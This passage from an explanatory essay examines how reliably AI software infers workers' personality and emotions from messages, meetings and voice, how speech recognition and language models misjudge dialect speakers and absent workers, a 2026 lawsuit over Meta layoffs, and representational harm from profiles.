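The bigger problem for employers is that people in a budget meeting mostly talk about the budget, rather than how they feel and why, as they would in a video diary. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that questions written to draw out a particular trait gave more valid scores than generic ones, because the answers contained more information about that trait. Project updates aren't designed to draw out traits such as neuroticism,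 so they probably contain less information about them.

### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is hard to picture. One way is to ask how often the software would put someone in the correct half of the workforce. If the true trait and the inferred score both follow a bell curve, and *r* is the correlation between them, then a person whom the software scores in the top half is really there with probability

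1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The formula comes from splitting both scores at the middle. The chance of being in the top half on both is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π, and since the software puts half of all people in its top half, dividing by 1/2 gives the result.

| Correlation | Of 100 people scored in the top half, number really there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 56 |
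| 0.3 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
| 0.72 | 76 |
| 0.9 | 86 |

The software's highest correlation for any trait, using LinkedIn profiles or group discussions, was about 0.2. At that level, 44 of every 100 people it calls more extraverted than average are not, compared with 50 if the label were assigned by coin toss.

*Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles* tested human judgement rather than software. Someone using profiles to judge which of two people was more extraverted was 1.5 times as likely to pick the right person as the wrong one. This means they were right only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

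Some studies report accuracy instead of correlations, and the formula helps to compare them. In *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people's personality*, Popa, Cola and colleagues had GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral classify the writers of student essays and Facebook posts as high or low on each trait. GPT-4's best average on the essays was 58%, which the researchers call close to guessing. By the formula, however, this matches a correlation of about 0.25, roughly as good as most of the results in the table of studies. Accuracy can also mislead when most people fall into one category. About 71% of the Facebook sample counted as high in openness, so a program that called everyone open would have been right 71% of the time, while no model did better than 67%.

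People at the extremes are even harder to identify, and employers are likely to care about them. Suppose a firm uses a score that correlates with anxiety at 0.3 to find the most anxious tenth of its staff. On the same bell-curve assumption, only about 22% of the people it picks would belong to that tenth, compared with 10% if it picked at random.

A company that makes thousands of hiring or staffing decisions could gain something from being right 56% of the time rather than 50%, and tests with modest correlations have long been part of hiring for that reason. This is a fair defence of using a weak score as one input among several, across many decisions, but the overall gain doesn't help a worker whose own score is wrong. The software also can't reliably identify which scores are wrong. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT's stated confidence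 in its personality ratings was a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Does it match what observers say?

Researchers can reasonably test software's inferences against observers' judgments as well as self-reports. A colleague may be a better judge than the person themselves of whether that person is overbearing in meetings. Software agrees much more closely with observers than with self-reports, but this result is easy to misread.

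In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about how they had behaved in particular situations. Three trained people scored the typed answers using a guide that described low, middling and high answers. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, then scored the answers using the same guide. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.68 for the students and 0.73 for the workers, averaged over the five personality traits.

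A vendor could truthfully advertise this as matching trained human raters, but the raters' scores did not match the interviewees' own accounts very well. Among the working adults, the correlation between the raters' scores and those accounts was 0.36 for agreeableness, 0.28 for extraversion, 0.14 for openness, 0.07 for emotional stability and practically zero for conscientiousness. Llama had learned to score an answer as a trained person would, which is useful for scoring answers consistently but is little guide to what the interviewee is like outside the interview. Chawota and colleagues got similarly high figures, averaging 0.83, when they trained models to predict people's evaluations of a written answer.

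The raters in the chatbot study were also strangers who had read a few hundred words. People who have worked with someone for years know far more. Sylvara and colleagues cite research in which ratings by other people predicted outcomes better than self-ratings did. A study comparing profiles built from workplace messages with the views of long-standing colleagues would be much more informative than another comparison with strangers.

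Software also often does poorly at telling traits apart, which a single correlation doesn't show. A person who comes across well tends to get good scores on everything. Härtel found this with Copilot, as did Sylvara and colleagues in their own work. Härtel also found a general bias towards flattering ratings and a tendency to rate people within a narrow range. A profile with five separate scores may therefore be closer to one overall impression of the person.

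### Does it predict job performance?

An employer might not care whether a score measures conscientiousness properly, as long as people with high scores do better work. There is little evidence on whether they do. Sylvara and colleagues tested whether the machine's scores predicted anything about interviewees that a personality questionnaire did not, and found that the scores did not improve predictions of job performance.

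The machine scores did better on other outcomes. Among the working adults, scores for agreeableness explained an extra 8 to 10% of the variation in how often people said they did helpful things beyond their job, such as showing a new colleague around. Some of the scores also added a little to predictions of stress and job satisfaction. The researchers ran about 120 such tests, and about 20 came out positive, compared with about six expected by chance. The scores therefore probably add some predictive power, though the results were not consistent between the students and the workers.

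The interviewees reported all these outcomes themselves, including performance, which they rated with statements like "I am very competent at what I do." A supervisor's rating or a sales record would be a better test. None of the studies described here shows that a personality score drawn from ordinary emails or meetings predicts job performance.

Software's personality scores are likely to predict little about job performance, since even a proper questionnaire measure of conscientiousness correlates with performance at only about 0.2. If software's score correlates with conscientiousness at 0.2, and is related to performance only through that trait, its correlation with performance would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. By the formula above, a worker in the top half of such scores would have a 51% chance of being in the top half for performance. A score could still predict performance in another way,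 for example by reflecting how clearly someone writes, but then the employer would do better to assess the writing openly.

### Do expressions reveal feelings?

Emotions change from moment to moment, so a questionnaire filled in last month cannot show whether software has identified an emotion correctly. The closest equivalent to a personality questionnaire is to ask people how they feel at the moment of recording. Developers more often check their software against the instructions given to an actor ("say this angrily") or the opinions of people who watched or listened. Software can pass either test without correctly identifying what anyone felt.

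Researchers have long disputed whether emotions can be inferred from facial expressions. The psychologist Paul Ekman and others argue that people have a small set of basic emotions, including anger, fear and disgust, and that each has a characteristic facial expression that evolved. They cite experiments in which people from very different cultures match photographs of posed faces to the same emotions more often than chance.

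In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), five scientists who began with different views, reviewed how often angry people scowl and how often people who scowl are angry. Posed photographs can't answer either question. They concluded that adults scowl in perhaps 30% of the cases when they are angry, which is more than chance but means that most anger occurs without a scowl. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, or have a stomach ache. Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry information, but they reject inferring anger from a scowl without knowing the situation.

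A later meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) supports the review. People who felt one of the classic emotions showed the full expression that the theory predicts about 13% of the time, and at least part of it about 23% of the time. The strength of the feeling correlated with that of the expression at about 0.3.

Defenders of the theory of basic emotions have two good replies. One is that laboratory studies look for a few stock expressions and miss the variety of real ones. Cowen and colleagues (2021) used machine learning on six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as at weddings or during fireworks. This is impressive evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but the study did not measure what the people in the videos felt. The other reply is that people hide their feelings,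 so an angry person's failure to scowl doesn't show that anger has no natural expression. That may well be right, but it would also make the software less reliable at work, where people have more reason than usual to hide what they feel.

The two camps therefore disagree more about where emotions come from than about what a camera in a meeting can show about them. On either view, a single expression at work is weak evidence of what a person feels.

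### Voice and text

The pitch, loudness and speed of a voice are fairly good clues to how worked up a speaker is, but they are less reliable for telling delight from fury. The speaker's words help with that, so systems that use both words and tone usually do better than those that use tone alone.

Software identifies emotions much less accurately in natural speech than in acted speech. On some well-known collections of acted recordings, it identifies the intended emotion more than 90% of the time. In a 2025 competition at Interspeech, a speech technology conference, teams had to sort podcast clips into eight emotions. Feng and colleagues (2025) reported that their system beat more than 95% of the entries with a macro-F1 score just above 0.4. Macro-F1 averages performance over the eight emotions and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect system would score 1, and guessing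 among eight equally common emotions would score about 0.125, so these systems do perform better than chance. But answers were marked against the emotion listeners thought they heard, which is easier to match than what the speaker felt.

The sentiment of a text is a property of its words and may not match the writer's emotion. "The release is a disaster" is a negative sentence, whether the engineer who typed it is in despair or cheerfully fixing the problem. Language models are good at identifying sentiment, and Popa and colleagues mention earlier tests in which GPT models did well on sentiment tasks but poorly on personality. Errors arise when a dashboard presents the sentiment of messages as the mood of the people who wrote them.

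*Can Third-Parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that social media users said they had felt with guesses made from their posts by human readers and language models. The models almost always did better than the human readers, but both had serious trouble identifying the reported emotions. So a model may well judge the emotion in an employee's message more accurately than the employee's manager would and still often be wrong.

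Older sentiment tools had trouble with workplace vocabulary. Software developers, for example, "kill" processes and discuss "fatal" errors without being upset. Jongeling and colleagues (2017) ran four sentiment tools on developers' comments and found that the tools did not agree with human readers or with each other, so a researcher's conclusions could depend on the choice of tool. Language models should handle this vocabulary much better, but studies of workplace text still mostly compare software's results with readers' labels, and rarely with how the writers felt.

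### Why rare conditions produce mostly false alarms

Even a good detector gives many false alarms when it looks for something uncommon. Suppose 5% of a firm's 1,000 workers are burnt out, and a tool flags 80% of those who are (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who are not (its specificity). The tool would correctly flag 40 workers and wrongly flag 95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
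| Burnt out | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not burnt out | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. A manager who has heard that the tool is "90% accurate" will probably assume that a flagged worker is 90% likely to be burnt out, which is about three times the real likelihood. The tool also misses ten people who need help, and anyone who sees no warning on the dashboard may be less likely to ask them how they are.

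These figures are invented and favour the tool. If its score instead had a correlation of 0.3 with burnout and it flagged the same number of people, about 15 of the 135 flags would be correct. For rarer problems, a larger share of flags would be false, even with the more accurate tool. If 1% of staff were harassing colleagues, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce eight correct flags and 99 false ones.

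Running the tool continuously makes the problem worse. If it checked everyone weekly and its errors were independent from week to week, about a third of the healthy workers would get at least one false flag within a month. In practice, the tool would probably keep misreading the same people. Fewer healthy workers would then be falsely flagged, but each would be flagged repeatedly, which would look like mounting evidence.

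Such a tool can still be useful. A flagged worker in the first example is about six times as likely to be burnt out as a random colleague. If a flag leads only to a friendly conversation, reaching 40 burnt-out workers may justify 95 unnecessary conversations. The same 95 errors would be indefensible if flags went into personnel files.

### Will better models fix this?

Most of these studies used models from between 2023 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. GPT-4's poor results on LinkedIn data, for example, could soon be out of date as evidence of what the technology can do. But some errors don't come from the model, so a better model wouldn't necessarily fix them.

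Better models and engineering should remove much of the instability between runs, since averaging results across runs already removes most of it. They should also handle jargon better and distinguish traits more clearly. Fine-tuning can correct a tendency to rate everyone too favourably. Chawota and colleagues found that validity rose steadily with the sophistication of the model and how closely the researchers had fitted it to the task. Plain prompting had the lowest validity and fine-tuning the highest. An employer who judged the technology by pasting emails into a chatbot would therefore be testing its least accurate form.

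Fine-tuning a model to infer personality requires labelled examples, and the labels normally come from questionnaires. The model therefore learns to predict how people would have filled in the questionnaire. In most cases the employer could ask them to fill it in instead, and they would know that they were being assessed. People do flatter themselves when a job is at stake, which is the usual objection to asking them, but they also watch what they write once they know that software is scoring it.

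A stronger model still has only the text to work from, and short texts leave out a lot. In the study by Sylvara and colleagues, people typed an average of 48 words per answer to the chatbot, compared with 166 words per spoken answer in earlier face-to-face interviews. The researchers think the short answers gave raters and software too little information. Work messages are often even shorter than these answers.

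AI writing tools are a newer source of this problem. Koizumi and colleagues had a DeepSeek model tailor the students' résumés to particular job advertisements, then inferred personality again. The inferences became more accurate for some traits and less accurate for others. As more people use software to draft their emails, profiles built from those emails will partly reflect the software's writing.

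A model also cannot determine what counts as a correct inference. Employers often say they want to detect burnout, for example, but there is no agreed test for it. Rotenstein and colleagues (2018) reviewed 182 studies of burnout among doctors and found at least 142 definitions of it. Estimates of how many doctors were affected ranged from 0% to 80.5%. A better model could apply any of these definitions more accurately, but someone would still have to choose one, and that choice could determine whether the tool flags almost nobody or most of the staff.

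## Which workers are misjudged more often?

Profiling software makes more errors about some workers than others. It may transcribe their speech incorrectly, rate their words more harshly than the same words from a colleague, or have less of their work to analyze. These problems need different remedies. Better speech recognition would help a worker whose accent causes transcription errors, but not one who has less work on record because she spent three months on maternity leave.

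### Speakers the software mishears

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) made unequal transcription widely known. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Some transcripts were unusable, with error rates of at least 50% for more than a fifth of the clips from Black speakers and under 2% of those from white speakers.

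This is partly because developers trained these systems mostly on the speech of white Americans. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety with its own consistent rules of pronunciation and grammar. Its speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reports that this feature most often led to errors in a study by Wassink and colleagues. Most English speakers also do this when they talk fast, but less often. Many past tenses end in such a cluster, so a meeting transcript can turn "we missed the deadline" into "we miss the deadline", which makes one late delivery look like a habit.

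Grammar also causes speech recognition errors. In African American English, "she be checking the logs" means that she checks them regularly. Martin and Tang found that recognisers make more mistakes around this use of "be". If a recogniser transcribed the sentence as "she'll be checking the logs", the transcript would wrongly record a promise to check them.

Some of the gap in speech recognition errors between Black and white speakers may come from the recordings. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) re-examined the collection that supplied Koenecke and colleagues' recordings of Black speakers, and found that sound quality varied between recording locations. Koenecke and colleagues had shown that the gap persisted when both groups said the same short phrases, so grammar can't explain all of it, but recording quality could still contribute. Li and colleagues still found worse results for African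 American English with Whisper, a newer system, so their objection is to the size of the gap.

Newer speech recognition systems have not closed this gap. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) concludes that speech recognition still does not serve speakers of African American English equitably, and collects similar results for other accents. Whisper is more accurate on North American accents than on British or Australian ones, and a 2025 study found that errors on the English of Newcastle, in north-east England, were closely linked to features of the local dialect. In a large audit of commercial services, accuracy correlated with the geopolitical standing of a speaker's country of birth, even after the researchers accounted for linguistic differences.

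Within the United States, Wassink and colleagues found the fewest speech recognition errors for white speakers in the Pacific Northwest, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English (spoken by members of a Native American nation) and Chicano English, in that order. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), which reviews this work, also describes a study in which systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. There is good evidence that these gaps exist, but it is much less clear how large they are when current products are used in ordinary meetings, and the 2020 figures may no longer hold.

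People with speech impairments have a similar problem. Koenecke and colleagues later studied the sentences that Whisper invents and found more of them in recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, apparently because these speakers pause for longer. Aida Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute warns in Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026) that transcription errors can distort what non-native speakers and people with speech impairments say, but the article has no measurements of its own.

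Developers do seem able to make speech recognition more accurate for people with speech disabilities. The 2025 Interspeech Speech Accessibility Project Challenge used more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with speech disabilities. The best team reached a word error rate of about 8%, and 12 of the 22 teams beat an older version of Whisper. The recordings had one speaker at a time, which makes them easier to transcribe than meetings, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from developers' choice of training data.

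A bad transcript can make a worker look better or worse, depending on what the profiler measures. Software that counts helpful explanations will find fewer of them in garbled text, so a misheard worker will look less helpful. Software that searches for angry outbursts may miss those too, making the same worker look calmer than they are. Under a rule like ASPECT's, which gives a low score when there is no evidence, transcription errors most reduce a worker's scores for the qualities employers want to see.

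### The same content, judged differently

A model can score people unequally even from a perfect transcript if its scores depend on how they talk. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this with a method that psychologists first used on people. In the original 1960 version, listeners in Montreal rated the personalities of speakers without knowing that some of the voices belonged to the same bilingual person, speaking once in French and once in English. Any difference between that person's two ratings had to come from the language.

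Hofmann and colleagues paired posts in African American English with versions in standard American English and asked language models, including GPT-4, what the writer was like, without stating the writer's race. The models associated words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty" more strongly with the writer of the dialect version, and matched that writer with less prestigious jobs.

When the researchers explicitly asked about African Americans, the models' answers were much more positive. Developers had trained some of the models on human feedback to make them less offensive, which improved their answers about named groups but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect. An employer who checks a product by asking it about racial groups could therefore get reassuring answers from a model that marks down Black staff.

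GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, but the problem has also appeared in other languages. Bui and colleagues (2025) paired sentences in seven regional German dialects with standard German. Every model they tested associated the dialect speakers with more negative traits and showed the same bias in decisions about them. The models showed more bias when the prompt stated that a person spoke a dialect than when it only included text in the dialect. This is the reverse of the American result, so a test that detects bias against one group may miss it in another.

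Neither study shows how much this matters for a real workplace profile. The models were given very little information, so the dialect was bound to weigh heavily. A profiler with three months of someone's messages has much more evidence, and many people who speak a dialect at home write standard English at work. The risk is greater with meeting transcripts because people speak less carefully than they write. Bad transcription might offer some protection, because a recogniser that "corrects" dialect into standard English can remove the cue that would have prejudiced the language model, even when it gets the meaning wrong.

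The evidence on gender and emotion is more indirect. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) told five language models to answer as a man or as a woman and name the emotion that an event would cause, such as a serious argument with someone dear to them. The models tended to name anger for men and sadness for women. This shows that the models have learned the stereotype, but not how often it changes a mood score, because role-play is a different task from reading a colleague's email. If it does change scores, the same irritated message could count as anger from a man and as distress from a woman, and a manager would probably respond differently to each.

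For neurodivergent workers, such as those with autism or ADHD, the direct evidence is even thinner. Brandsen and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models that turn text into numbers for other software to use, and found that many sentences about disabilities, such as "I have autism", had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber". That would affect someone who mentions a diagnosis in a chat that the software reads. Most people don't mention one, and the more common worry is about writing style. An autistic engineer who writes "This is wrong. Use the other function." may intend no hostility, but a model that learned politeness from other people's emails might score the message as hostile. This is plausible because the personality questionnaires behind such scores treat warmth and small talk as signs of traits, but Brandsen and colleagues tested words about neurodivergence,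 not how neurodivergent people write.

### Workers who leave less data

Absence is the simplest reason a worker might be misjudged. Suppose software adds up everyone's output over 26 weeks and one worker is on leave for 12 of them. If she otherwise works at the same rate as a colleague who works all 26 weeks, her total will be 54% of his. The transcripts, the model and the count can all be accurate, but the difference in totals is due entirely to her leave.

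Dividing by weeks worked fixes the arithmetic, and the same correction works for part-time staff, but other problems remain. Someone who has just come back from leave will spend time catching up, so her first weeks may look slow. Software that tracks trends may show a sharp fall in her activity just before the birth of her child. The software may also have less data on her, and Watanabe and Ishimaru's estimates were worst for people with very few messages.

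A lawsuit against Meta is about this problem. In May 2026, Meta notified nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce, that they would lose their jobs. On 13 July, 26 of them sued anonymously in a federal court in California. All say they had taken, requested or been approved for legally protected leave in the previous two years. ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026) reports that about half had taken it because of pregnancy, a new child or a relative who needed care.

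The complaint alleges that Meta used a "constellation" of AI systems to score and rank employees and pick people for the list. According to Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, it names:

- Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant,
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications and documents,
- a productivity score drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email,
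- dashboards showing how much each person used AI tools,
- AI-assisted performance reviews.

Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) reports that the dashboards allegedly sorted staff into categories such as "AI Native" and "AI Enabled". The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* reports the complaint's claim that an engineer announced the device monitoring in an internal post that few people would have noticed. Communications are only part of the data in the complaint, and the reports don't show how much weight they had, if any.

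The plaintiffs' main allegation is that Meta did not pause these systems while people were away. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff says her AI-adoption score dropped after her leave because the system treated the time as a gap. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that counting absences as poor performance harms women more, because women take more leave for pregnancy and caregiving.

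Meta says that people made the decisions. In a sworn statement that Meta gave the court, Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department, said business leaders used documented, neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan also said that AI made none of the selections and that leave and disability played no part in them.

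The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a manager can make a decision personally and still rely on a rating that software helped to produce. Doan's list includes past performance ratings, and the plaintiffs say these ratings depended partly on how much people used AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Meta also denies this, saying that AI use was not a basis for choosing whom to lay off or for performance reviews. It would be more useful for an arbitrator to ask where the ratings came from than who signed the layoff list.

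On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He also found that money could later compensate for most of what they stood to lose, such as pay, shares and health insurance. He treated four plaintiffs on work visas differently because they might have to leave the country within 60 days. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes his finding that this harm was "more than mere 'speculation'". He told Meta to explain how it had chosen those four.

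The plaintiffs' main difficulty was evidence. Orrick wrote that "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Wiessner explains in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that Orrick had to accept Meta's sworn account for the time being because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut it with. Black (2026) reports in *'Wave of the Future'* that Orrick added that the arbitration would have to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

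At a hearing on 24 August, the latest reported step in the case, Orrick said that the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a longer order preserving their jobs. The record so far did not persuade him that they would probably win, and he thought arbitration was a better place for their claims. In arbitration, they can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). No court has found that Meta used AI to choose people or that it discriminated against anyone, and the public may never learn what an audit finds because the arbitration is confidential.

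An audit would matter because the 26 cases cannot show that leave made a layoff more likely. The plaintiffs all have a connection to leave because the lawsuit is about leave. If 6,000 Meta employees had taken leave in those two years and the company had chosen employees for layoff at random, about 600 of them would still have been on the list. The plaintiffs need to compare the layoff rate for people who took leave with the rate for similar people who did not, and Meta holds both figures.

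### What a small error does to selection

Comparing rates also shows how much harm a biased score can do. Suppose two groups of workers are equally good at their jobs, but software scores the first group correctly and everyone in the second 0.3 standard deviations too low. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) This shift is small, and the two groups' curves would overlap almost completely.

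Suppose the employer promotes everyone above a cut-off that selects the top 20% of the first group. That cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the true average. A member of the second group needs a true score of 1.14 (0.84 + 0.3) to reach it, and only about 13% have one. The second group's promotion rate is therefore 0.63 times the first group's. US regulators have a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) suggests a selection method is putting a group at a disadvantage, and 0.63 is well below that.

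With 1,000 people in each group, the employer would promote 200 from the first and about 127 from the second. The 73 who miss out have true scores just above the line. The best people in the second group would still be promoted, so their success would not show that the system is fair.

The gap widens as the employer becomes more selective.

| Share selected from the correctly scored group | Share selected from the under-scored group | Ratio |
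|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 13% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.43 |

In layoffs, the employer selects the workers with the lowest scores. If it dismisses the lowest-scoring 10% of the first group, the same error means that it dismisses about 16% of the second, whose members are then 1.6 times as likely to lose their jobs. That difference fails the four-fifths test when the employer compares dismissal rates, but passes when it compares retention rates, because those are 90% and 84%, a ratio of 0.93. For layoffs, it makes more sense to compare dismissal rates.

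The four-fifths rule is also unreliable for small groups. If an employer promotes four of 20 people from one group and three of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.75, and one more promotion in the second group would have made it 1. Most teams are about this size, so an employer can rarely detect a bias of 0.3 by looking at a single team.

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption. None of the dialect or accent studies measures how far a commercial workplace profile shifts anyone's score, and the true shift may be larger or close to zero. Unequal measurement can cause harm even without a consistent shift. If a system gives a middling score to anyone it has little data on, people with few messages will rarely score near the bottom, but they will also rarely score near the top.

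### Aren't managers biased too?

Human managers also misjudge workers, and this is the best reply to the points above. The Montreal experiment was run because people judge others by how they speak, and language models presumably learned their biases from what people wrote. One of the Meta plaintiffs says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs. If that is true, the manager was ready to penalise leave without the help of software. A worker whose boss dislikes her accent might reasonably prefer to be assessed by software.

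Software also has some advantages over human managers. An auditor can run the same message through it in two dialects, thousands of times, and a developer who finds a bias can correct it for every customer at once. Until that happens, every customer's software has the same bias. A prejudiced manager affects one team, whose members can often move to another, but a worker marked down by a widely used model could get the same result at her next employer, where she may not know the software is in use.

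Average accuracy does not show which workers are misjudged more often. The model in *From Tasks to Traits* mostly beat trained raters, but a system can be better on average and still worse for a minority. A fair comparison has to report errors separately for each group and compare the system with what the employer would otherwise use. That is usually a supervisor who understands the worker's accent and knows the reasons for their absences. Since managers usually see the scores, the most realistic test compares managers who have them with managers who do not.

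The hardest part of measuring which workers are misjudged is choosing what counts as the right answer. If researchers use managers' ratings, software that copies the managers' prejudices will look more accurate than software that avoids them. Sales or the number of cases resolved are better measures, though not neutral, because they depend partly on which accounts or cases each worker was given.

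Researchers can test for some errors without knowing each worker's correct score. They could score the same meetings twice, once from the software's transcript and once from a careful human one, and see whose scores change most. They could rewrite a sample of messages in another dialect and compare the scores. To measure the effect of absence, they could delete 12 weeks of data from workers who were never away and check how far their scores fall. An employer could run this last test in an afternoon, on records it already has, before using the scores to decide who keeps a job.

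## How does a profile change the way a worker is represented?

A profile can harm a worker even if they keep their job, pay and bonus, by leading colleagues to see them as manipulative or thin-skinned. This is representational harm. Research on it is mostly about social groups, so the theory needs some adjustment to fit a profile of one person.

### From groups to individuals

In 2017, Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach used the term for harm from output that changes what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, which Barocas and Wallach co-wrote, divides such harm into four types, with examples from software that labels photographs:

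- reifying a group, or treating a contested category as a natural fact, as when software sorts every face into male or female,
- stereotyping, as when it labels female doctors as nurses,
- demeaning, as when it labels a religious group's wedding clothes a "costume",
- erasing, as when it fails to label someone in a hijab as a person.

The paper says that none of these is a harm to a specific individual. On that view, a profile that calls one engineer "defensive" does representational harm only if it feeds a belief about a group the engineer belongs to. The paper does recognise one related harm to individuals, which is imposing a category on people without their involvement and so denying them the ability to self-identify. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) counts this as a representational harm in its own right, and quotes someone frustrated that classifiers get "integral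 parts of my identity wrong".

Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, drop the requirement of a group. In their example, a bank asks loan applicants how long they have been in their current job. The answer may predict repayment well for most people and still be a poor reason to turn down someone who has just changed jobs. Elstner and Potthast propose having the person write a description of themselves and comparing it with the record the system used. The method suits lending, where many of the relevant facts are easy to state. It would be harder to use on a personality profile, because few people would describe themselves as manipulative even if they were.

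The narrower definition is useful because it doesn't count every unflattering description, such as an honest bad reference, as a harm. But a description can wrong a worker without involving any group, either by being misleading or by revealing something the worker had good reason to keep private. If the definition is widened to include these cases, the standard types of harm fit workplace profiles fairly well.

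The definition of stereotyping needs the least change to apply to worker profiles. Corvi and colleagues define it as treating the members of a group as alike, different from everyone else, and more or less authentic members depending on whether they have some characteristic. Even a flattering characteristic can be a stereotype. A profile that praises a woman in customer support as "naturally nurturing" would be stereotyping her if the software inferred this from her gender, and her manager might then consider her for support work but never for negotiating contracts.

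Demeaning labels can come directly from the questionnaire. The one Shang and colleagues used for ASPECT has a facet called ingratiation. One participant took this to mean sycophancy and gave themselves 1 out of 5. The model gave them a 4 because they routinely paid people compliments. After reading the examples, the participant settled on 2 to 3. Another agreed that they used charm but objected to "flirting", and a third accepted "humorous" but not "teasing". All three mostly accepted the behaviour the software had identified but disputed the labels for it.

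Erasure usually refers to people being left out. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes leaving a group out from describing it in terms that belong to another, typically dominant, group. An individual profile most often leaves out context. Elstner and Potthast describe a German care allowance form that rates people's independence in daily activities on a four-point scale, and so does a poor job of capturing conditions that come and go. A monthly mood score would have the same problem with a worker who has two terrible days in an otherwise good month.

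### Harm without a decision

Corvi and colleagues use an idea from the philosophy of language, that saying something is also doing something, to explain how a description can do harm by itself. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question but makes a request, and its effect is that someone passes the salt. They likewise separate what a system does with a sentence, such as belittling someone, from the sentence's effects on the world. They argue that one effect, reinforcing a harmful social hierarchy, occurs as soon as the system generates the output, while effects on people's beliefs may come then or later.

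The claim that harm is immediate is hard to accept for an individual profile, because it is difficult to say who is worse off if nobody opens the file. But a manager who has read that someone is "defensive" may stop giving them frank feedback, and may hear their next reasonable objection as more defensiveness.

This is plausible, but the literature on representational harm offers little evidence of how often it happens. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) points out that researchers can only infer such harms from things they can observe. This should not be difficult for workplace profiles. Researchers could show two groups of managers the same email, tell one group that software rates the writer as defensive, and ask both groups how hostile the email sounds.

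A profile differs from the impressions colleagues already form of each other in ways other than accuracy. Those impressions are often bad, and software may even judge personality slightly better than a stranger does, so the case against profiles would be weak if accuracy were all that mattered.

A profile lets people learn about a colleague without revealing anything in return, whereas getting to know someone usually works in both directions. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that simulate a particular person, and gives the example of a job candidate who practises on a model of the interviewer. In a real conversation, the candidate would have to reveal something about themselves while learning what the interviewer likes. With the model, they can try a boastful style and then start again with a modest one, without the interviewer learning anything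 about them. A profile is less powerful than such a model because the reader can't test different approaches on it.

A profile also gives every reader the same impression of a worker. Without one, a worker whose first manager finds them abrasive may get on well with the next, but this is less likely if both managers read the same profile. Workers can improve a colleague's opinion of them by behaving differently the next day, but a profile that covers 90 days of messages will take weeks to change.

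A worker with an undeserved bad reputation might benefit from a profile that draws on what they actually wrote. Workers also profile their peers, sometimes out of admiration. *Workers are using AI to study colleagues they admire* (Hale, 2026) reports that people ask AI why their colleagues are better than they are, then copy what those colleagues do. Ambitious people did this long before AI, and it seems mostly harmless. But the admired colleague may never find out, and the same request would work just as well for profiling a rival.

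### Why a work self is not an average

The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to theatre in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). People perform for an audience and can drop the performance backstage. A waiter who is gracious in the dining room may go into the kitchen and mock the guests. Both are ways of acting that suit the people present, and Goffman did not treat either one as the real waiter. They work because the guests can't hear what goes on in the kitchen.

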